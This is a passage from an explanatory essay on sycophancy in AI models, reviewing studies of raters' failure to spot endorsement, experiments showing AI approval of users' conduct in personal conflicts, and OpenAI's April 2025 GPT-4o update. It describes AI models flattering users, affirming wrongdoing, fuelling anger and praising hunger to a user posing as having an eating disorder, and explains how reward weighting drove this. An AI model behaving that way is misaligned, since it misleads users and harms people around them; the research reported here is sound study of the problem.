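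How the person writes matters too. Chi and colleagues compared posts by 14,040 people who had used both kinds of forum. When they vented, people used more all-or-nothing language, such as "never" and "everyone", and wrote more about blame. In all three roles, GPT-5.6 endorsed more and showed more of the supportive behaviours when answering venting posts. The woman's claim that nobody has ever respected her would benefit from a second look, but it may make a model more likely to agree with her.

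### What the lay raters noticed

Chi and colleagues then compared the judgments of 94 lay raters with those of two clinically trained raters. The clinically trained raters confirmed 30 cases of endorsement, counting each endorsement feature in an answer as one case. The lay raters caught 18 of the 30.

That is a success rate of 60%, but with only 30 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%, and the uncertainty is greater if several cases came from the same answer. The rate also means little without the number of false alarms, because someone who randomly labeled about 60% of all answers as endorsing would also be expected to catch 18 of the 30.

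On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the lay raters scored 0.08 for endorsement and the clinically trained raters scored 0.40. With agreement as low as 0.08, a lay rating of endorsement contains very little information about the answer.

The difficulty seems to be specific to endorsement. In the first version of the study, the lay raters' average agreed with the AI judge's combined score for soothing and reframing about as well as the average of two psychology researchers (0.55 and 0.47, for answers without a role). For endorsement, the lay raters' agreement with the AI judge was 0.22 and the researchers' was 0.81. The researchers rated only 20 answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast is large.

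A plausible explanation is that most people can tell whether a reply sounds caring, but endorsement is harder to recognise. To see it in "she can't stand to see you doing well", a rater has to notice that neither the woman nor the AI knows why the sister said what she said. The sentence is easy to mistake for comfort, and a rater who has read only one side of the quarrel may think it is true.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar gap with different raters and material. Three experts in communication and a larger group of online workers scored 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Agreement was typically 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between experts and online workers. The workers also tended to see more empathy than the experts. Experts agreed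 well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the person's experience through questions (0.76), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of that experience (0.29). Specific, visible behaviours are easier to rate, but agreement on endorsement was still low in the first version of Chi and colleagues' study, even though they gave lay raters descriptions and examples of specific behaviours.

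Clinically trained raters do not always judge answers differently from lay raters. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists answers to real questions from a counselling website. Therapists had written some of the answers, and ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama had written the others. Both groups rated the AI answers higher than the human-written ones. The raters were not told that AI might be involved, and neither group was good at recognising which answers AI had written.

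Wang and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was clear, supportive and respectful, whether it addressed the question, and how much they liked it overall. They also asked therapists whether it was professionally acceptable. Neither group was asked whether the answer accepted one side's account of a dispute. Therapists using a generic form may therefore reward the same qualities as lay raters, including the greater length of the AI answers. Together with the results from Chi and colleagues, this suggests that detecting such endorsement requires both a trained rater and a direct question about it.

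Wang and colleagues also found that 74% of participants would rather turn to a human therapist than an AI if they needed support, so liking a written reply evidently didn't determine whom they would want to rely on.

### What a reward model would learn from a near tie

Lay raters in the September study gave the friend answers an average helpfulness rating of 2.87 and the therapist answers 2.78. A reward model trained on such ratings would barely reflect the difference in endorsement.

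Even a small difference between the two averages can matter, because training amplifies small gaps. Suppose raters' scores are independent and have a standard deviation of one point around each average. A rater would then prefer the friend answer about 52.5% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 0.10 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the starting model wrote both kinds of answer equally often, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share of friend answers to about 73% at the optimum.

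A lead of 0.09 points is too small to show that people prefer the friend answer. In the first version of the study, therapist answers to venting posts scored 0.32 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but that difference could also have been due to chance. A reward model trained on samples this small could push the assistant toward either kind of answer without anyone intending it.

A reward model also has no label telling it which answer is the friend's, and two very different patterns in the ratings could produce the same tie. Assume for simplicity that the two answers soothe equally, and that the friend's answer has one unit more endorsement and one unit less reframing. Then

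score gap = (reward for endorsing) − (reward for reframing)

The gap is zero if raters care about neither behaviour or like both equally. In the first case, training doesn't push the assistant to endorse more or less often. In the second, the assistant scores highest when it does both, telling the woman that her sister is cruel and then adding a thoughtful remark about insecurity. A reply can do both, since endorsing and reframing had a correlation of only −0.10.

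The two averages alone fit either case. PRISM-X gives some support to the second, because its ratings rose with specificity and, separately, with sycophancy. In both cases, lay raters do not penalise endorsement enough for the friend's answer to lose.

Chi and colleagues point out in the first version that raters did not rate the therapist answers lower, so a developer could use a therapist-style instruction without losing much user approval. But the developer would need a reason other than the helpfulness ratings to choose it. Asking annotators directly about endorsement wouldn't solve the problem either if their answers are as unreliable as an agreement of 0.08 implies.

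### How good a standard clinical judgment is

Agreement between the clinically trained raters was 0.40, well above the lay figure but still low for a standard by which to judge other raters. The two often disagreed about whether a reply counted as endorsement. The low figure may be partly statistical, because this type of index tends to be low when most answers receive the same score. With only two raters, the study also can't show how much of the disagreement is specific to them.

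*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at disagreement among clinicians. Three psychiatrists practised rating together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

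Interviews afterwards showed that much of the disagreement came from the psychiatrists' different priorities. The first psychiatrist began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third stressed how little an AI knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and wanted it to state that it was an AI and not a professional. The third gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 for making the AI's limits clear, while the first was content if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the first gave an answer a 4 on this quality, the third nearly always gave it a 2.

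The psychiatrists disagreed less in points than their low correlations suggest. Their scores typically lay about half a point from their shared average on a five-point scale. Most of the answers were fairly good, and when answers differ little in quality, even small disagreements make up a large share of the variation in scores. Still, averaging the first and third psychiatrists' scores for the AI's clarity about its limits gives a 3, which neither of them believed was right. Clinical training can help a person recognize endorsement, but clinicians do not all agree on what good support is, which complicates any plan to let them set the standard.

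The comparison by Chi and colleagues is also limited because it included only first replies, so it provides no evidence about how the conversations would have continued. A therapist might reasonably accept someone's account at first and question it later. An endorsing first reply could also do more harm than it seems to if the rest of the conversation assumes that the sister is malicious.

The raters were also reading about strangers' distress, so they are a good model of paid annotators but weaker evidence for the new title's claim about what *users* cannot see. The woman herself knows her family and might immediately spot a wrong guess about her sister. But she also made the original accusation, so she may be the least likely to notice when an AI accepts it too readily.

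Most importantly, Chi and colleagues did not send the answers to the people who wrote the posts, so nobody measured how the answers affected them. Reddit users may also differ from people who confide in an AI. The study shows that lay raters are poor at detecting a behaviour that psychologists have reason to worry about. It is still unknown whether that behaviour in an AI answer leaves people angrier, lonelier or less able to repair a relationship.

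### Ratings from people who chose an AI and people who did not

Even when people rate support they received themselves, their ratings depend partly on something outside the text. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, told them which kind they had, and had them exchange text messages with that partner for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human partners were strangers who had the same instructions as the AI to listen with empathy. The main analysis covers 944 people.

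Participants who talked to an AI reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction if they had asked for an AI partner than if they had not. Among those who talked to a human, having asked for one made no detectable difference.

Another AI model then graded how empathic the AI partners had been. The grades were practically the same whether people had chosen an AI or had wanted a human, yet those who had chosen an AI reported more empathy from their partners. Grading only empathy could miss other differences between the conversations, but the most likely explanation is that the two groups experienced similar replies differently.

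The study by Shi and colleagues does not establish that being given a choice makes support feel better, because it randomised the partner but not the choice, and people who choose an AI differ from people who choose a human. Before the conversation, those who chose an AI expected it to be 1.93 points less judgmental than a stranger on a seven-point scale. Those who chose a human expected no difference in judgment and thought a human would be much more supportive.

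In the randomised part of the study, some people got the kind of listener they wanted and others did not. Among people who wanted an AI, those who got one were 1.22 points more satisfied, out of seven, than those who got a human stranger. Among people who wanted a human, those who got one were no better off on any of the four measures, and were 0.52 points less satisfied than those who got an AI. If getting their choice were enough to raise people's ratings, this group should have benefited too. The results fit better with the idea that people who expect an AI to be supportive and non-judgmental are more likely to experience it that way. The AI also wrote nearly four times as many words per message as the human listeners, which may explain some of its advantage.

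On either explanation, a rating depends partly on the attitude a person brings to the conversation. A paid annotator has not decided to seek support. Annotators will underrate AI support if they are more sceptical of it than the people who turn to it, and overrate it if they are more enthusiastic.

For training, though, much of this bias may cancel out, because annotators usually compare two AI answers and a general dislike of AI support lowers both scores. The bias matters if it changes which answer they prefer. That could happen if people who choose an AI to avoid judgment especially dislike having their account questioned. They might prefer the friend's answer about the sister, while an annotator who isn't trying to avoid judgment finds the two equally good. Shi and colleagues did not compare different styles of answer, so this is a guess. If it is right, people who use AI for support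 could clearly prefer endorsement, even though the two styles nearly tied among Chi and colleagues' lay raters.

Attitudes to AI support change with exposure. After the five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The share who named an AI as a preferred partner for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who named a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Neither share changed much among people assigned impersonal topics. Annotators read AI answers for hours at a time, so their attitudes may shift too, but they may react differently from people receiving support because the replies they read address someone else's troubles.

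## Advice on personal conflicts: the sycophancy experiments

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether an AI agrees with false claims. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons by Anthropic's paid annotators. Other things being equal, annotators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, though truthfulness also helped. The researchers then compared answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions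 got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so they probably erred because the false answers were convincing, not because they liked to hear they were right.

Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and an AI can flatter someone without agreeing with any claim they make. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user while affirming their conduct. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image.

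The two kinds of sycophancy need separate tests. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) mentions a comparison in which Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement about facts, but the least sycophantic on the *ELEPHANT* (2025) benchmark, which tests social sycophancy.

### How often AI models side with the user

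In their first study, Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured the share of answers that approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took an explicit position.

| Prompts | Number | Human approval | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
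| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements describing a harmful act or plan, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

On the advice questions, the models approved of users' actions more than twice as often as humans did. Humans approved 39% of the time. In the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the paper's title, the models' rates ranged from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3 and averaged 87%. The gap is therefore 48 percentage points. According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which taken literally would put the models at only about 58%. The 49 is probably the average of the percentage-point gaps for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), with human approval of the harmful statements counted as zero.

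These rates leave out most of the answers. An AI judge sorted the replies, and the researchers kept only those that openly approved or disapproved, because human checkers often disagreed about subtler cases. For the advice questions, this removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. If all answers count, the preprint's figures imply that the models openly approved in about 25% of cases, twice as often as humans (12%), and that the larger difference was in open disapproval, at about 3% for the models and 19% for humans.

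The Reddit result is harder to interpret. On the forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used the top comment as the community's verdict and told the models to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). The 51% rate shows that the models were poor at recognising cases in which Reddit blamed the poster, but it does not by itself show a bias towards the user, because a model that answered at random would say "NTA" half the time. ELEPHANT includes a better test of bias, which describes the same conflict from each side and counts how often a model clears both people.

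In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which accepts that the experiments show cause and effect but questions their methods, mainly the choice of human baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the letter's main point, that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter one another too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answer that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute because many people treat AI as a neutral source, and judgments from ordinary online workers gave similar results. They concede that friends and relatives might respond differently. The choice of baseline affects the estimate of how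 much more sycophantic AI is than humans, but not the experiments on users, which compared one AI with another.

The models in the study are also old, since the researchers tested them between March and August 2025. Anthropic has more recent figures from an automatic classifier, which it ran on conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also says that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These rates are not comparable with the 51% on Reddit posts, because the classifier used criteria such as whether Claude pushed back and kept its position, and the user may often have been right in these conversations.

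### How approval affects people in a dispute

Suppose the woman whose sister humiliated her at dinner later doesn't invite that sister to her birthday, and the sister finds out and is hurt. The woman asks an AI whether she did anything wrong, and it says her decision was reasonable. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how such answers affect the people who receive them.

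Studies 2a and 2b used written scenarios. In one, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of the day. Reddit users had judged the man to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's answer was that he wasn't. Participants imagined being the person in the scenario and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

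Study 3 had 800 participants, who each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI in a live, eight-turn chat. The AI was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. For half the participants, the AI was instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". For the other half, it treated their actions as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. In both conditions, the AI was polite and empathic, and it didn't suggest an apology or any other step unless the participant asked about it.

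The table shows how people who received approval differed from those who received disapproval.

| Outcome | Study 2a (804 people) | Study 2b (801 people) | Study 3 (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answer | 9% higher | 15% higher | 9% higher |
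| Intention to use the AI, or ask the adviser, again | 13% higher | Higher, no percentage given | 13% higher |

The percentages compare averages on seven-point scales, so the differences in points are easier to interpret. In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 when the AI approved and 4.2 when it disapproved, and they were half a point less willing to repair when it approved. Based on the paper's confidence intervals, these differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations, and the difference in rated quality is about 0.3. The effects on judgment were smaller than in the written scenarios, perhaps because people already have a view of their own conflicts.

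Participants in the written scenarios also wrote a message to the other person in the story. After a disapproving reply, 75% of messages included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than marking a scale, but participants wrote these messages on behalf of a character and nobody received them. According to the preprint, the instructions for study 2a asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", so some may have repeated the verdict they had just read.

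The live chat is the most relevant to training because participants rated advice about their own lives. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating from the approval group would exceed one from the disapproval group about 59% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.36. If a model initially gave the two kinds of answer equally often, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share of approving answers to about 97% at the optimum. This assumes that people who compared the two answers directly would show the same preference. It also assumes that a developer had to choose between only these two kinds of answer, though real assistants can answer in many other ways.

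### Whether people can discount the flattery

Study 2a varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and study 2b varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it. Neither change made a detectable difference to the reply's influence, although participants in study 2b trusted the adviser more and rated the reply higher when told a person had written it. In the same study, approval had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

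It is less clear whether people notice the flattery. Stanford (2026), the university's news report on the research, suggests that they could not tell, because participants called both versions of the AI objective at the same rate. The evidence appears to come from written reflections, and in the preprint only 7% of the approval group and 8% of the disapproval group mentioned objectivity at all. With so few mentions, the similar rates are little evidence of what participants noticed.

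Knowing about the flattery may not help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chat with 2,610 people, all using the approving AI. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a longer warning that also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing. Both warnings reduced people's trust in the AI and their intention to use it again, and people who saw the longer one also rated its answers lower. Neither warning had a statistically significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

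The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The longer warning reduced rated quality by 0.14 standard deviations and belief in being right by 0.09, though the data are also consistent with a reduction in belief of 0.20. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had decided to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results for the two warnings about sycophancy, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends meets that standard. People who saw that warning rated the AI lower without becoming meaningfully more willing to make amends, so a lower rating does not necessarily mean that an answer had less influence.

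### Approval compared with a neutral answer

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, with no neutral condition. The one-point difference in belief could have arisen because approval made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Participants did not rate their belief before the chat, so the data can't separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues list the missing neutral condition as a limitation and say that people often mistook answers intended as neutral for approval.

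Study 3 shows that an AI can influence how people see their own conflicts, but not which group ended up closer to the truth. This limits its support for the paper's claim that sycophancy distorts judgment. The written scenarios at least had Reddit's verdict as a standard, but the live chats had none, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts. The AI approved or disapproved regardless of the facts. If the woman had good reason to leave her sister off the guest list, the disapproving AI would have misled her.

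*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second step removed any remaining validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI. Disapproval may therefore account for much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. But participants in the two studies answered different questions, and someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' live chat with a neutral AI and their original questions would show how much of the effect comes from approval.

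People did prefer the sycophantic AI to the neutral one in another of these studies. Each of the 500 participants had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabelled AIs: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training a reward model on these choices would leave out the reasons for them. The neutral AI may have sounded colder than an ordinary assistant, since the researchers had removed its validating language.

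Participants' ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. About 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 each received feedback on their emails from one version. The objective version was best at keeping to correct answers under pressure, but participants rated it the least respectful and satisfying. The two sycophantic versions did not score detectably higher than the uninstructed one, though with only about 50 people per version in each study, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. The uninstructed version was also already quite agreeable, endorsing users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test.

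Conflicts in private life may be an exception. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies, from critical to extremely flattering, to conflicts at work and in private life. In most cases, they did not find the more flattering replies warmer, and ratings of warmth fell once the flattery became obvious. But when the conflict concerned a personal relationship, these ratings rose again at the most flattering level. People may see strong validation as support when someone close has hurt them.

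### Do the ratings used in training reward taking sides?

The experiments show what people might reward, but they used AI instructed to give contrasting answers. Existing datasets record people's preferences between ordinary answers. *ELEPHANT* examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three such datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were not detectably more likely to accept the user's framing. This suggests that the raters mainly rewarded comfort rather than endorsement of the user's account.

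Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI judge first decided whether the user's claim was valid, then scored how far each answer agreed with it. The margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Across all claims, it was 10.6 points for crowdworkers in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 for visitors to Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries. Some of this preference for agreement is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right.

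For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margins were very different:

- Chatbot Arena: 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer.
- Anthropic's crowdworkers: 3.4 points in favour.
- Community Alignment: 2.3 points against.

This pattern suggests that if the woman wrongly says her sister has no right to be hurt, Arena visitors would clearly favor an answer that supports her, while the other two groups would hardly favor it at all. A plausible reason is that Arena visitors rate answers to their own messages, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were only asked to imagine that they had written the request. If so, annotators would be better placed to judge advice about a quarrel when they aren't involved in it. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who did the rating.

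The smaller margins could also be due to chance. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100, random variation could move the margin by 10 to 14 points in either direction. The Arena result is probably too large to be explained by that much variation, but the other two can't be distinguished from zero.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that annotators generally prefer flattery and so teach it to AI. Their results leave open the possibility of a narrower problem with personal advice. When the stakes were high rather than low, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's dataset. If a developer combined ratings from both sources, the average would hide this difference.

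### What is good for a person and what they owe others

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measure people's sense of obligation more than their wellbeing. After a single exchange, participants rated their agreement with three statements, which were combined into a measure of willingness to repair. The statements were that they ought to apologise, take some step to improve matters, and change as a person so that the conflict does not recur. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologised, whether the other person accepted, or whether either of them was better off.

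Whether the woman owes her sister an apology is a separate question from whether apologizing would be good for the woman herself. She may owe one even if making it is painful and does her no good. An AI that tells her she did nothing wrong might spare her that pain, but her sister would not get the apology she is owed. The woman may also have done nothing wrong but still benefit from reaching out first, because she misses her sister. If her sister has bullied her for years, she might not owe another apology or benefit from making one.

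The two often coincide, since people generally benefit from close relationships, which depend on repair after conflict. This is the strongest reason to think that the effects found in the live chat would harm users. Some philosophers would add that treating others well is itself part of a good life. But each argument needs a premise that the experiments did not test.

The sister does not rate the answer, so her interests affect the rating only to the extent that the woman takes them into account. Even if the rating perfectly captured what was good for the woman, a model trained on it could still learn to give advice that is unfair to her sister.

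Judging what the woman owes also requires a moral standard, and the one in these experiments is culturally specific. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and the verdicts for the written scenarios came from Reddit. Whether leaving a sibling off a guest list calls for an apology depends partly on what families expect of one another. People elsewhere might reasonably reach a different verdict, or care more about keeping the peace than about who was right.

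In their largest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks, or to have no such conversations. The sycophantic AI did not change emotional wellbeing compared with the other two, or time spent with other people compared with the neutral one. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they found their conversations with the AI more helpful.

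## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the experiments on personal conflicts, researchers instructed an AI to approve of whatever users had done. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that behaved similarly, though the company had not intended it to. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake: a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

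In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article that cites Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger.

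OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This is close to endorsement, which lay raters had trouble recognising in answers to people in distress.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

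### How the thumbs signal tipped the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't explain in either account what the primary signal measures.

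A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman who left her sister off a guest list asks whether she was right. A flattering answer praises her courage, and a frank one says that her sister's hurt is understandable. The primary signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 below the frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 above. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, then

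combined gap = −0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 1.3w − 0.5

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.5/1.3, or about 38%.

Around that point, training turns small changes in the thumbs weight into large changes in behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often, and β is 0.1 as in earlier examples. At the optimum, the model gives the flattering answer about 25% of the time with a thumbs weight of 30%, and about 82% of the time with a weight of 50%.

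The weight is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. If the thumbs scores were spread twice as widely, the same two answers would be 1.6 apart, and the flattering one would score higher overall once the weight reached about 24%.

The flattering answer can win even if the thumbs signal doesn't change. With weights of 70% on the primary signal and 30% on the thumbs signal, the frank answer leads by 0.11. If a third signal rewards up-to-date information, scores both answers equally, and has a weight of 25% taken entirely from the primary signal, the flattering answer leads by 0.015. OpenAI reported something broadly similar. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change "had looked beneficial individually". Those changes may not have been reward signals, so the arithmetic shows only one way harmless-looking changes can combine badly.

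OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The company called it an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams found the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI has not published how it weighted the training signals, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal.

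Evidence also suggests that sycophancy mostly begins before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each training stage. The models were already about as sycophantic after learning to follow instructions from example answers as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

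This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues studied where a model's usual level of sycophancy comes from, while the April incident was a sudden rise above that level, and none of the three models learned from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings by ChatGPT users. But the result weakens a broader conclusion people often draw from the incident, that user ratings are the main reason AI assistants flatter. Each ChatGPT update also involves new example answers, which may have contributed.

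### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though they included some questions about suicide and health. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

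Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Employees gave the New York Times a less favorable account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that the model was off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. But they imply different failures, because OpenAI describes testers who were vaguely uneasy, while the employees describe a team that had correctly identified the problem.

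OpenAI also ran an A/B test for the update, giving new versions to some users, keeping others on the old one, and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH performed best of the several candidates, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update, HH, because some experts disliked it, even though its test results were good. It released HH because of the positive signals from users. A week later, it described that decision as "the wrong call" and said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, considered the decision the biggest miss because OpenAI had trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

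That criticism of the decision is fair, but one case can't show how much weight such experts deserve in general, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers disliked an update that turned out well. A better reason to listen to them is that their judgment didn't come from the same source as the training signal.

### What an A/B test can show about benefit

Users in an A/B test don't choose which version they get, so a difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the model. But the test can only detect differences in what the company measures, and OpenAI's tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

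OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs up. If users in the test then gave it more of them, this confirmed that the training had worked, but not that thumbs up were a good training target, because anything the ratings missed in training they would also miss in the test.

How often people return is less closely tied to the training signal, but ambiguous. Return visits often do show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", as an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times. But the figure also rises when a woman comes back every night to hear that her sister is cruel, and it falls if she gets good advice, rings her sister and has nothing more to ask.

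The data scientist varunprajan argues in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* that an update can improve overall metrics while making things worse for the most vulnerable users, and that a company as large as OpenAI could probably measure this precisely.

A small test could not reliably detect an increase in a rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised this rate by a fifth, a test with 100,000 people in each group would include about 70 such people in the group without the update and 84 in the group with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across 800 million users, the same increase would affect about 112,000 more people. Nobody knows whether the April 2025 update had any such effect. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs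 of psychological distress, so even a very large test would have missed it.

### The users who complained

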